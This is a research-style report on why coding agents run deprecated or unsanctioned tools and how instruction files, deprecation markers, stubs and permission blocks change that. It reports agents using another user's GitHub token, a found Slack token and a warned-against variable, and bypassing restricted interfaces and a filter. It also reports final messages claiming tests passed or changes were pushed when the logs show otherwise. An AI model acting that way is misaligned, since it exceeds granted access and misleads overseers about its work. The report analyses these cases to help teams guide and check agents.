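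### Other explanations for the priority of written rules

The agents' response to the added sentence shows that they could recognize the convention in the code and apply it, so inability to do so doesn't explain why they had followed the file before. The result doesn't identify the actual reason, because an agent that obeys clear instructions would obey this one regardless of why it had followed the file.

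The sentence also combined a rule giving the code precedence with an instruction to look for inconsistencies. The precedence rule probably made the difference for Claude Code, since the agent had already noticed the conflict in nearly every run. For Codex CLI, the instruction to look for inconsistencies may have mattered too.

A simpler explanation is that a rule is explicit. "Use `print()`" states what to do, whereas an agent reading a file full of logging calls has to infer that it should keep using them. The experiment by Zhu and colleagues favors this explanation. Their written rule and code example had the same rank because both were in the user's request, yet Sonnet followed the rule in all 30 runs and the example in 8. The comparison isn't perfect, because only the rule stated its priority over existing code.

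Rank alone also doesn't easily explain the `STYLE.md` result. `STYLE.md` was an ordinary file in the workspace, so it presumably reached the model as tool output, just as the code did. Agents still followed it over the code in every trial. But the tasks apparently told agents to reread the file, which could have given it some of the request's authority.

Following the rule may also be a reasonable interpretation of the conflict. Suppose a team decides to switch from printing messages to logging them and updates its instruction file first. Until someone converts the old code, the repository looks the same as one with an outdated instruction file, even though the code is what's outdated. An agent that can't tell which came first might reasonably assume that the written rule is what the team wants now. Claude Code's remark that the existing modules went against the file fits this interpretation.

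Rank, explicit wording and a reasonable guess about intent may all contribute. To separate them, an experimenter could put the line "Deploy to production with `scripts/release.py`" in the instruction file, in `docs/RELEASING.md` or in a comment, without changing anything else. If rank is the main cause, the line should have much less influence outside the instruction file, even when the agent reads it. If explicit wording is the main cause, the line should work about equally well wherever the agent reads it.

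### From coding conventions to scripts

The experiments tentatively suggest that written rules influence agents most, followed by code closely related to the task, then the model's default. The evidence that written rules outweigh existing code is stronger, since three research groups found this with different tasks. Whether existing code outweighs the default depends more on the circumstances. It almost always did when the prompt asked agents to follow conventions, but it had much less effect in the experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, and the Pydantic names show how persistent a strong default can be.

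Agents may also follow each rule less reliably when they are given many. Most of the experiments that found near-perfect obedience tested one rule or a handful. In the main test by Huang and colleagues, each task came with 25 to 35 rules, and 12 models followed between 72% and 86% of the applicable ones. The models followed 66% to 79% of the rules that went against their usual behavior. Agents may therefore follow a line about deployment in a long instruction file less often than the smaller experiments imply.

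Applying this order to scripts is an inference. These agents were mostly deciding how to write new code. A coding convention usually appears in several files, while a deployment script may have one caller or none. Running a script can also change production immediately, which might make an agent more careful, though no experiment here measured that.

If the order does carry over, a line in the instruction file naming `scripts/release.py` should usually override both the Makefile and the familiar name of `deploy.sh`. An outdated line naming `deploy.sh` should override them just as often, even if the agent had read enough of the repository to suspect a problem. `docs/RELEASING.md` is harder to place in the order because it contains a written rule, but the agent has to find it, and the request doesn't identify it as authoritative.

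Xu and Wu's sentence giving existing code precedence over documentation worked well in their projects, where the instruction file was always the outdated source. In this repository the document is current and the Makefile is outdated, so the same sentence could lead an agent to run `deploy.sh` by mistake. A general rule about which kind of source to trust is safe only if the team keeps that kind of source up to date, and naming the approved script avoids relying on that.

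When no rule reaches the agent, only the Makefile and the agent's own defaults are left to guide it, and both probably lead to `deploy.sh`. The agent could still ask the developer. Mohammadi and colleagues tested how often agents stop when a required value is missing by deleting every file that held it. Claude Opus reported that it was blocked in all 8 runs, Claude Sonnet in 2 of 8, and GPT-5 in Codex CLI in none. In the example repository, nothing is visibly missing because `deploy.sh` exists and works, so even an agent as cautious as Opus would have less reason to stop.

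## Observation of agents at work: familiar tools, uneven compliance and incidents

Agents obeyed a clear written rule almost every time in the repository experiments, but they seem to do worse in real projects. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues checked 6,541 commits by coding agents, from 268 public repositories, against the instruction files in force at the time. Of the 2,053 instructions they could test, the agents never followed 37.3%.

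### How well agents follow real instruction files

Voria and colleagues used language models for most of the checking. One model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions and kept the 6,552 that were explicit, required something concrete and would leave a trace in the changed files. For each of these, a second model wrote ten small checking programs and, to test them, ten pairs of invented commits, one following the instruction and the other breaking it. A program was accepted if it passed at least two of these tests and its results largely matched those of another of the ten programs. This gave 4,123 instructions a working check, but for half of those, no commit touched a relevant type of file.

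Compliance was close to all or nothing. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit and only 8.3% in some commits but not others. This is partly because 540 instructions had just one relevant commit and could only score 0% or 100%. But even among instructions with at least five relevant commits, agents followed 86.2% either every time or never.

| Kind of instruction | Instructions checked | Average compliance |
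|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

When Voria and colleagues dropped the instructions with few commits, only one difference between categories held up, the one between implementation details and testing. GitHub Copilot averaged 66.0% compliance, Claude Code 52.2% and Codex 51.2%. Copilot's lead over Claude Code also held up, but its lead over Codex did not. The agents' instruction files differed, and the comparison doesn't adjust for that, so Copilot may have had easier instructions.

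The checking programs weren't very reliable. A hand check of 94 found that 67 worked correctly. The most common fault was treating an example in the instruction file, such as a particular file name, as a requirement. A program with that fault could fail every commit it checked, so some of the 37.3% is probably the checker's error rather than the agent's. Other programs erred in the agents' favor by reporting compliance when they found nothing to check. There was also no comparison with agents that lacked the instruction, so an agent that would have used the right naming style anyway counts as compliant.

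Even so, agents may well comply less with real instruction files than with experimental ones. The median file in this collection had 638 words, and Huang and colleagues also found lower compliance when agents had dozens of rules to follow.

The study provides little evidence about which script an agent runs, because it had to exclude instructions whose effects don't show in a commit. Build-and-run instructions made up 8.8% of the explicit, concrete instructions, but 2.9% of those that a checker could observe. The study would also have excluded an instruction such as "Deploy with `scripts/release.py`".

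In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real sessions for cases where a developer objected to what the agent had done, and found 16,118. The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38% of these cases. The share was 49% for agents run in a terminal and 32% for those in a code editor.

The researchers also tried to assign causes. They attributed only 2.4% of episodes to a default that overrode an explicit constraint, as when an agent wouldn't call an available model because its own knowledge was out of date. This figure may understate the role of habit, because the label is hard to apply. In 36.5% of episodes the cause was a failure to follow a clearly received instruction, a residual category that could include many habits, and in 26.9% the cause was unclear from the log. Two human annotators agreed on the cause only 65% of the time. The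 method also misses every wrong choice that the developer didn't notice, such as running an unsanctioned `deploy.sh` that works and draws no complaint.

### Retired tools and old versions

Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) describes a test of a new command-line tool that the SharePoint Framework team was preparing to replace its old project generator. The team wanted to know before the wide release whether agents would use the new tool. The agent ignored it and, apparently out of strong habit, typed the old generator's command, `yo @microsoft/sharepoint`, from memory. When the testers told it to use the new tool, it concluded that they were being imprecise and used the generator anyway.

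Microsoft attributes agents' preference for familiar tools to training data. An old tool may have ten years of tutorials and forum answers behind it, while its replacement has only a few announcements. A generic name adds to the problem, because a model can mistake "the new CLI" (command-line interface) for a description of the old tool. In one reasoning trace, the model considered whether a standalone tool had been released, found too little to confirm it and stayed with the established one.

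This explanation comes from a practitioner and was published without the number of runs, the name of the model or a comparison condition. It is plausible, given that extra training text raised a model's preference for one service in the experiment by Blankenstein and colleagues. But the trace also fits a simpler explanation, that the model didn't know the new tool existed. If so, the model should switch after reading proof that the new tool exists, whereas a model that prefers the old tool should keep choosing it.

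Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, measured a related problem, how often agents add out-of-date versions of third-party software to a project. They wrote 60 tasks that never mentioned a package or a version, such as setting up a Python project for heavy matrix calculations. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash attempted each task three times. A version requirement counted as stale if it excluded the latest release. The table leaves out runs in which the agent didn't add the expected package.

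| Package system | Stale runs, Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs such as tests, accounts for most of the stale runs. Without it, the stale rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. GitHub Actions has no command that looks up the current version, so both agents wrote versions from memory, such as `actions/checkout@v4` when the latest release was v7.0.1. In Go, Python and JavaScript, the agents usually ran a package command that fetches the newest release, or left the version open. With Maven, Opus looked up versions in the online registry in 24 of 30 runs and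 DeepSeek in 14, which probably explains much of the gap between them.

The old versions therefore came mostly from memory, as we would expect from Microsoft's account. But a trained habit can also help, because an agent that automatically types `go get` gets a current version without having to remember one.

Some of the stale versions were deliberate. One project had to run on Java 7, so both agents usually chose an old release of the Kotlin language that still supports it. Both also chose an older version of a Go package because later versions needed a newer Go than the machine had. DeepSeek had a weaker reason in another run, where it saw the latest release of a database connector but chose a much older one "for predictability". All of these count as stale because the standard was the newest release, though a team might have approved an older one.

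YUL is a program that blocks a stale version and tells the agent which one to use. After a block, Opus moved to the latest release in 39 of 42 stale runs and DeepSeek in 52 of 54. Since they switched so readily, the agents probably lacked information rather than preferring the old version. DeepSeek sometimes suspected that the message was an attack, and in one run it reasoned that "v7 doesn't exist". The model in Microsoft's test similarly took a tool newer than its training data for someone's mistake.

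### Borrowed credentials and an ignored warning

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, describes several cases from the company's internal use in which the model used something without permission.

In one incident, a user asked the model to open a pull request on GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. It searched an internal system, found a misplaced access token that it knew belonged to a different user, and used that instead of asking its own user to log in. In another, the model needed to search the company's knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a Slack token on the machine and used it to message a question-answering bot in a public channel from its user's account. Staff had intentionally given it broad permissions on that machine.

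In the case closest to the deployment problem, the model used a feature of an internal tool in a clearly unsupported way, which required setting a variable whose name included `DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED`. The model can't have missed the warning, because it had to write those words to set the variable. A team that renames a script `deploy_DO_NOT_USE.sh` relies on the same kind of warning.

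Anthropic found similar behavior in tests where Opus 4.6 had to complete impossible tasks through a graphical interface. When a web page's controls were broken, the model often got around them with JavaScript or an exposed programming interface, although its instructions allowed only the graphical interface. These tests come closer to a plain choice between a sanctioned tool that fails and an unsanctioned one that works.

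The published cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary work. Anthropic asked its staff to report surprising behavior and received hundreds of observations, so the published cases are ones that somebody found striking. It also ran a monitor over about 10% of the model's actions in Claude Code and found "occasional" incidents of the same sort. There is no count of those incidents or of the times when the model lacked a credential and stopped to ask, so a rate can't be calculated.

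The causes are uncertain too, because nobody reran the task with a harmless-sounding variable name or with a supported way to do the job. The model may have disregarded the warning, or it may have read "something else" as not covering what it was doing. A single case shows that a prominent warning sometimes fails, but not how many times the same warning had worked before.

Later documents suggest improvement but don't show that the behavior has gone. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview still notes a willingness to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of the testing of that model, reports fewer destructive actions than with Opus 4.6 and attempts to get around restrictions in under 0.01% of completions. In a heavily used model, even that rate could mean many attempts, and because most completions involve no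 restriction, it doesn't show how often the model tries to get around one when it meets one. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) finds "no new concerning alignment properties", which leaves open how much of the old behavior remains.

### An approved tool that the agents couldn't use

An agent can also end up with the wrong tool while doing what it should. *My agents weren't allowed to use the tool I was testing* (Saxton, 2026) describes a two-week trial of a new search tool that Adrian Saxton set up for a group of agents at home. Every agent's file listed the new tool, and the routing notes gave it priority, with the old tool as a fallback. When Saxton called the new tool directly, it answered correctly.

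On the first day, Saxton ran one job the way it would normally run, on a schedule and with only a scheduled job's permissions. The harness refused the call to the new tool because, unlike the old one, it was not on any list of permitted tools. Without this test, every agent would have requested the new tool, been refused and correctly fallen back to the old one. The output would have looked fine, and the only evidence would have been one line in each transcript. After two weeks, Saxton's comparison of the two tools would have shown a perfect match because both sets of results would have come from the old tool.

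Adding one line to the permissions fixed the fault. Earlier checks had missed it because a direct call bypasses the permission layer, and because naming a tool in an agent's file doesn't give the agent permission to call it. The example repository would have the same problem if its instruction file named `scripts/release.py` and allowed `deploy.sh` as a fallback, but the harness blocked `scripts/release.py`. The agent would be unable to run the script however the file was worded.

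### Sorting the cases

Reason's classes fit most of these cases, with one addition for faults in the setup.

| Case | Class | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Old SharePoint generator | Mistake | The agent took the new tool's name for a loose description of the old one |
| Version typed from memory | Mistake | The agent probably believed the version was current |
| Old Kotlin release for Java 7 | No error | The project needed it |
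| Another user's GitHub token | Violation | The agent knew whose token it was |
| Slack token | Violation or faulty setup | The agent had broad permissions but no search tool |
| Variable with a warning in its name | Probably a violation | The agent wrote out the warning itself |
| Saxton's search tool | Faulty setup | The agents would have followed their instructions |

The term "violation" is best supported for the GitHub token, because Anthropic states that the model was aware of who owned it. With the variable, the model would have had to learn from the name that it shouldn't use it.

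None of the cases is a clear slip. Agents may rarely make slips, or they may correct them before anyone thinks them worth reporting. The instructions that agents never followed in the study by Voria and colleagues can't be classified, because a commit doesn't show whether the agent had read the instruction or how it interpreted it.

### Why wrong choices go unseen

Many developers learn what an agent did from its final message. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) calls this message "the primary account of what has changed" and says that both developers and later agents rely on it. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared final messages with the logged actions in 5,115 real sessions and found that the average message referred to only 9.4% of the actions.

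Many of these omissions are unavoidable. The median session had 59 actions and the median message made four claims, and few people would want to read a summary with 59 entries. The share of actions left out was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a report that omits many actions doesn't indicate that something went wrong.

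Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model each final message and asked it to reconstruct the log as a list of action types, such as reading a file or running a command. Its reconstructions scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Even a perfect reconstruction would not show which script had run, because running `deploy.sh` and running `scripts/release.py` are the same type of action.

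Some of the agents' claims had no support in the session logs. In one session the agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the text of the test files without running any tests. In another it reported pushing its changes, but the log contained no push. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36. Most of these 99 were claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, so the share of all claims with support is probably higher.

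The further an agent's actions departed from its stated plan, the more its final message tended to resemble the plan rather than the log. Suppose an agent says it will deploy with `scripts/release.py`, hits a missing credential and runs `deploy.sh` instead. Its summary could easily describe the planned deployment, though Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's action types are too coarse to test that case. Perhaps more likely, the agent would write "Deployed the new version to production", which is true whichever script it ran.

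## Trials of deprecation markers, warnings and instruction files

A team that has replaced `deploy.sh` but isn't ready to delete it can mark it as deprecated and name the approved script in an instruction file. Both measures depend on the agent reading them before it runs `deploy.sh`, and many deprecation markers are in places an agent may never look.

### Where a marker can go

| Place | When an agent sees the marker | In the example |
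|---|---|---|
| File name | When a listing or search result includes the file | `deploy_DEPRECATED.sh` |
| Header comment | When it opens the file, or a text search prints the line | Top of `deploy.sh` |
| Help text | When it asks the script for help | Output of `./deploy.sh --help` |
| Runtime warning | When the command returns its output | A line that `deploy.sh` prints |
| Package metadata | When it installs or looks up the package | None, since `deploy.sh` isn't a package |
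| Tool description | When the harness loads the tool's definition | None, unless the team declares the script as a tool |
| Instruction file | Usually at the start of the session | A line in AGENTS.md |

An agent that types `make deploy` without exploring the repository first would see only the instruction file's marker before it deploys. Renaming the script wouldn't warn this agent, because `make deploy` doesn't include the script's name. The team would also have to update the Makefile, or the command would break.

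Help text carries a risk of its own. If `deploy.sh` ignores its arguments, an agent that cautiously runs `./deploy.sh --help` starts a deployment.

An agent may miss a runtime warning because it discards part of the command's output. When Mehtiyev and colleagues gave agents an outdated test command, the agents piped its output through `tail` or `head`, which keep only the last or first lines, in every run that used it. Claude Haiku 5.5 also hid the error message in 16 of its 38 runs. Scripts often send warnings to the same place as error messages, so an agent could hide a deprecation warning the same way.

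Package metadata helps only if the agent consults it. Sharma and colleagues found that agents wrote version numbers for GitHub Actions from memory, so they wouldn't have seen a flag in a registry. Changelogs are also hard to use. In a pilot sample for *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (2026), only 38 of 165 releases had a dedicated section for deprecations. The notes used words like "deprecated" 211 times, words like "moved" 156 times and "instead" 96 times, so an agent that searches only for "deprecated" can miss notes that are worded differently.

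*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) points out that the model reads a declared tool's description while planning, which makes the description a good place for a deprecation marker. In Anand and Chattaraj's test, capable models also rarely chose tools whose descriptions contained outdated dates.

For `deploy.sh`, a header comment could read:

```
# DEPRECATED: do not use this script.
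# Production: run scripts/release.py (see docs/RELEASING.md).
# Staging: run tools/quick_deploy.sh.
```

The instruction file needs its own version, because the agent may never open the script:

```
Deploy to production with scripts/release.py.
Deploy to staging with tools/quick_deploy.sh.
Do not use deploy.sh or "make deploy"; both run the old procedure.
```

Both versions name a replacement for each environment, so an agent that follows the prohibition doesn't have to guess what to run. This wording is a suggestion, and nobody appears to have tested the same marker in each of the seven places.

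### Whether agents obey "do not use"

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) came closest to a direct test. Agents had to do a job through a service's approved route, which refused their requests. The documentation also described a legacy route, marked "do not use", that would have completed the job. Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model each worked in five repositories set up this way, under three conditions.

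| Instruction file | Runs that requested the legacy route |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 15 |
| Rules, including one for this situation | 0 of 15 |
| Neutral text with no checkable rules | 1 of 15 |

In 44 of the 45 runs, the agent stopped and reported the refusal. This is encouraging because the legacy route, like `deploy.sh`, would have worked. But the route had the marker in every run, so the test can't show how many agents would have used it without one. Agents in the experiment by Yang and colleagues switched far more often from a failing tool to an unmarked alternative, but the models and the type of failure differed.

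A prohibition has to name the thing it prohibits, which could make the model more likely to choose it. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured this effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, using 2,500 prompts with one natural answer. For example, the prompt might ask for the capital of France and forbid the word "Paris". Rana first measured *P*₀, the probability that the model would give the forbidden word if nothing prohibited it. The probability *p* that the model used the word despite the prohibition roughly followed this curve:

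$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2.95 - 2.76P_0}}$$

The curve gives a prohibition a failure rate of 5% for a word the model would never have used anyway and 45% for one it would always have used. A prohibition is therefore most likely to fail when it forbids something the model strongly tends to do by default.

We can judge whether the prohibition was counterproductive by how much it lowered the word's probability. A negative number means the probability rose. The last column averages Rana's figures over all the prompts in the row.

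| *P*₀ | Prompts where the model obeyed | Prompts where it disobeyed | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 465, average drop 0.90 | 438, average drop 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Below 0.2 | 942, average drop 0.02 | 62, average drop −0.41 | About 0 |

The prohibition helped a lot when the model was already inclined to use the word. When it wasn't, a few large increases in the word's probability canceled out many small decreases. Naming the word can therefore backfire, but across all the prompts, the prohibition raised the word's probability in only 27% of failures, and in 13% of successes.

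If this pattern carries over to scripts, prohibiting `deploy.sh` should help, because an agent without guidance would probably choose it. Prohibiting an obscure script in an archive folder would help less and might draw the agent's attention to it. The analogy is loose, though, because the result comes from one small model giving one-word answers to prompts that offered no replacement for the forbidden word.

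*Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (2026), a design report on an AI that questions physics students, describes a clearer backfire. The designers gave the model a list of phrases of praise to avoid, and praise increased. They recommend instead stating the property the output should have. A later test designed to draw praise produced none in 16 replies. The report doesn't describe a controlled comparison, so other changes to the system might explain the improvement.

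Evidence from coding gives less support to the idea that prohibitions are especially weak. In the main test by Huang and colleagues, agents broke 20.8% of rules that forbade or limited something and 23.8% of rules that required something. The two groups contained different rules, so this doesn't show the effect of rewriting a prohibition as a requirement. All 12 models did worse on rules that went against their usual behavior, scoring 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points below their overall scores.

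*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found a similar gap of 9.3 points. The paper suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y" because a prohibition requires the model to suppress a pattern it has already activated. It also proposes replacing "do not use Y, use Z instead" with explicit steps for using Z, but did not test this.

A prohibition may also have changed behavior in another of Dhuri's tests. OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository in all five runs without an instruction file and in four of five with the neutral one. With a rule against using credentials it hadn't been given, no found token reached the service, but only because a filter blocked the one the agent tried. By contrast, *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a single incident in which an agent installed a tool it had been told not to install,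 after new content made a general instruction to be resourceful more salient.

### Whether naming a tool makes agents use it

The evidence for naming the right tool is stronger. Gloaguen and colleagues tested four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had written instruction files. They also tested them on 300 tasks from popular repositories, using instruction files that the agents generated. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder.

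| Tool | Uses per task when the file named it | Uses per task when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| `uv`, a Python package manager | 1.6 | Fewer than 0.01 |
| Tools specific to the repository | 2.5 | Fewer than 0.05 |

Some of this gap could reflect differences between projects, since projects tend to name the tools they use. But Gloaguen and colleagues also ran the same tasks with and without the files, and agents used both kinds of tool more when the files were present. This is good evidence that a line naming `scripts/release.py` would make agents much more likely to run it.

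Describing the repository's layout was less useful. Most of the instruction files contained an overview of the code, but agents with a file didn't reach the relevant code in meaningfully fewer steps than agents without one. A list of folders that includes `scripts` is therefore unlikely to substitute for an explicit instruction about deployment.

The instruction files had little effect on whether agents solved the tasks. Developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and generated files lowered it by 0.5% on the popular repositories and 2% on the others. All three differences could easily be due to chance. Generated files increased costs by 20% and 23% on the two sets of tasks, and developer-written files by up to 19%, partly because agents ran more tests and read more files.

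*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* compared success under three conditions: no instruction file, the full file in every prompt, and a set of documents that the agent could open when needed. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, each three times per condition.

| Agent | No file | Full file | Documents on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
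| Codex CLI | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. Its own simulation put the chance of detecting a difference of 30 points at only 57%. But a review of near misses suggests why the files didn't help. In one, the agent built the required optimization but introduced a bug that more information about the project wouldn't have prevented.

Even an agent that programs very well may not know which deployment script the team approved. A file that names the script could therefore help with deployment even if it doesn't help with bug fixes.

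In one repository in the study, the instruction file included a seemingly useful warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the file, 2.44 times with the full file and 1.67 times with the information available on demand. This result is tentative because the researcher noticed the pattern only after the experiment and it rests on very few tasks.

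### Length, position and repeated rules

Developers often blame a missed instruction on the file being too long or the instruction being badly placed. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested these explanations in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instruction was to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. No agent wrote this comment without the instruction, so any use of it was a response to the file.

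| What varied | Range tested | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25 to 500 lines | 60.0–67.7% |
| Position of the instruction | Top to bottom | 61.8–67.7% |
| Number of instruction files | One, two or four | 61.7–68.2% |
| Contradictory instruction in another file | Absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically detectable. The evidence for no meaningful effect was strongest for length and contradiction. For position and the number of files, the results rule out only effects larger than about 6 points. A team can therefore probably add a deployment line to a file of ordinary length without worrying much about where it goes.

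The contradiction result is surprising, since Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between conflicting instructions. But the required comment was always in CLAUDE.md and the contradiction was in AGENTS.md, so the two files may not have carried equal weight. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if one file named both `deploy.sh` and `scripts/release.py`.

Compliance depended much more on the task than on the file's structure. Agents complied 84.4% of the time when making a button component, usually a single function, but only 45.1% when restructuring a sidebar, which involved about 17 functions. Within a session, each additional function reduced the odds of compliance by about 5.6% on average. At that rate, an agent that started at 80% compliance would be at about 69% ten functions later. McMillan found the decline only while analyzing the results, and it didn't appear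 as a steady trend in every task.

These rates are well below the one Zhu and colleagues found, where agents followed a rule in an instruction file in all 60 runs. Their rule explicitly took priority over existing code and applied to one decision, while McMillan's agents had to apply theirs again in every function. A production deployment is also usually one decision, which suggests a rate closer to Zhu and colleagues' result, but it may come at the end of a long session, when compliance could be lower.

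### When an agent applies a rule too broadly

An agent can also follow an instruction file in a way the file's author didn't intend. In Dhuri's main experiment, agents worked on small web services with and without a 278-word file of rules about security, money and data handling. Hidden tests checked whether the services did what the tasks asked. Three agents' scores barely moved, but Codex CLI, running GPT-6.1 Sol, fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it.

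| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Most of Codex CLI's loss came from one rule, which required any operation that a client might repeat, such as a payment, to check an idempotency key (a code that prevents a repeated request from taking effect twice). Codex CLI added this check to operations whose tasks hadn't mentioned it, and the hidden tests failed because they never sent a key. Another rule required agents to implement exactly what the task asked, but the file also required them to choose the strictest interpretation of an ambiguous requirement, so Codex CLI's reading was defensible.

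Codex CLI's own tests didn't expose the problem. In 11 of 36 steps with the file, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, but fewer than half of the hidden tests did. These steps came from only four repositories, because later steps inherited the earlier error, so we can't use them to estimate how often this would happen elsewhere. The perfect score with the neutral file shows that the rules caused the loss, rather than having a file at all.

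The rule "Always deploy with `scripts/release.py`" could have the same fault. It omits the separate staging script, so an agent might send a staging build to production. Stating which environment each script is for removes that ambiguity.

Written advice can also make behavior worse when it is hard to act on. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents given only guidelines did worse than agents given none in several categories of unwanted behavior. The paper attributes this to agents being told to make careful, precise changes but given the same general-purpose tools. This is a reason to check that an agent can run `scripts/release.py` before telling it to.

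Reading a short rules file adds little cost. In Dhuri's test, the file added $0.03 to the average $0.775 that Claude Code spent on a three-step task, and the neutral file cost about the same. Gloaguen and colleagues found larger increases, which came with extra testing and exploration. Codex CLI used about 24,000 more tokens per task with the rules than with the neutral file, so following a file's instructions can cost more than reading them.

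### Explaining why the usual approach will fail

Microsoft's *Your agent already has a plan* (2026) argues that recommending the right tool often isn't enough. By this account, an agent forms a plan from its training before it reads the documentation, and treats a recommendation as optional unless something contradicts that plan. The documentation should therefore name the usual approach, say that it will fail, and then give the correct one.

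In one set of trials, a coding agent had to upgrade a SharePoint Framework project. The agent usually edited the version numbers in `package.json`, but a complete upgrade also changes other files. A Microsoft command-line tool makes all the changes. When the documentation recommended the tool in a tip, the agent used it in one of five runs. After Microsoft added a warning that editing `package.json` alone "will result in build failures", the agent used the tool in all five runs.

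If the wording made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in 20. That would be moderately good evidence from a planned experiment, but Microsoft had already revised the text after earlier versions failed, which makes a lucky result more likely. Microsoft also tested only one task and didn't name the model.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explaining the failure either, because the warning also described what an upgrade involves and used a different kind of callout box. Microsoft says that the message matters, not the box, and that a vague warning changes nothing, but it gives no results for a version that changes only one of these features. The account of the agent's plan is also an interpretation, because a model that simply gave more weight to warnings would produce the same result.

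Still, the idea is plausible and easy to try. The warning about the slow test suite also named the consequence of the usual approach, and Claude Code appeared to take that approach less often. A better experiment would keep the position and formatting the same and compare a recommendation, a plain prohibition, an explanation of how the usual approach fails, and that explanation followed by the alternative.

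Applying the advice to `deploy.sh` is harder because the script still works. A warning that it will fail would be false, and an agent that ran it successfully would have reason to distrust the rest of the file. Microsoft recommends reserving such warnings for approaches that actually fail. The team could instead warn of a true consequence that an agent might miss when the command appears to succeed. For example, if `deploy.sh` skipped a database backup that `scripts/release.py` makes, the team could say so in the marker.

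## Trials of removing or blocking the wrong tool

A deprecation marker doesn't stop `deploy.sh` from working, so an agent that misses the marker can still deploy with it. The team could instead change what the agent finds or what happens when the agent runs the script.

| Change | If an agent runs `./deploy.sh` | Cost to people | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the script | The shell reports a missing file | Old habits and scheduled jobs break | The agent picks the staging script |
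| Replace it with a failing stub | The command fails and names the approved script | The same jobs break, but with an explanation | The agent misses the message or can't follow it |
| Put all deployment behind one command | It gets the approved procedure, if the team redirects the script | A new command to learn and maintain | The agent names the wrong environment |
| Restrict what the agent may run | The harness refuses | Rules to maintain and prompts to answer | The agent finds no approved way forward |

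No experiment compares all four in one repository, so the evidence for each comes from a different kind of test.

### Deleting the old script

Once `deploy.sh` is removed, it no longer appears in listings or searches. An agent may still type `./deploy.sh` from habit, much as agents in the experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues guessed an old folder that no instruction mentioned. The command then produces an error instead of a deployment.

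In this repository, deletion alone could make things worse. A file-name search for "deploy" would then return only `tools/quick_deploy.sh`, the staging script, and an agent might well use it for production. The team should rename that script at the same time.

People lose a command they may know by heart. Scheduled jobs that call the script stop working, and so does `make deploy` until someone updates the Makefile. Git keeps the old version, so anyone who needs it can restore it.

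References to a file often remain after the file is deleted. Xu and Wu, in their study of stale instruction files, cite a check of 356 public repositories, 23.0% of which had instruction files that named code that no longer existed. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in Codex CLI's own repository contained an instruction to update a document that was already gone. Searching for "deploy.sh" before deleting the file would catch most references to it.

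### A stub that fails and names its replacement

A stub keeps the file but replaces its contents:

```
#!/bin/sh
echo "Nothing was deployed. The team retired deploy.sh on purpose."
echo "Production: scripts/release.py. Staging: tools/quick_deploy.sh."
echo "If you can't run the right script, stop and tell the user."
exit 1
```

The message is short and goes to standard output because agents sometimes trim a command's output or hide its error text. Anyone who runs `make deploy` also sees it, since that target calls the same file. The message includes the words "on purpose" because an agent could otherwise mistake the failure for a bug and restore the old code.

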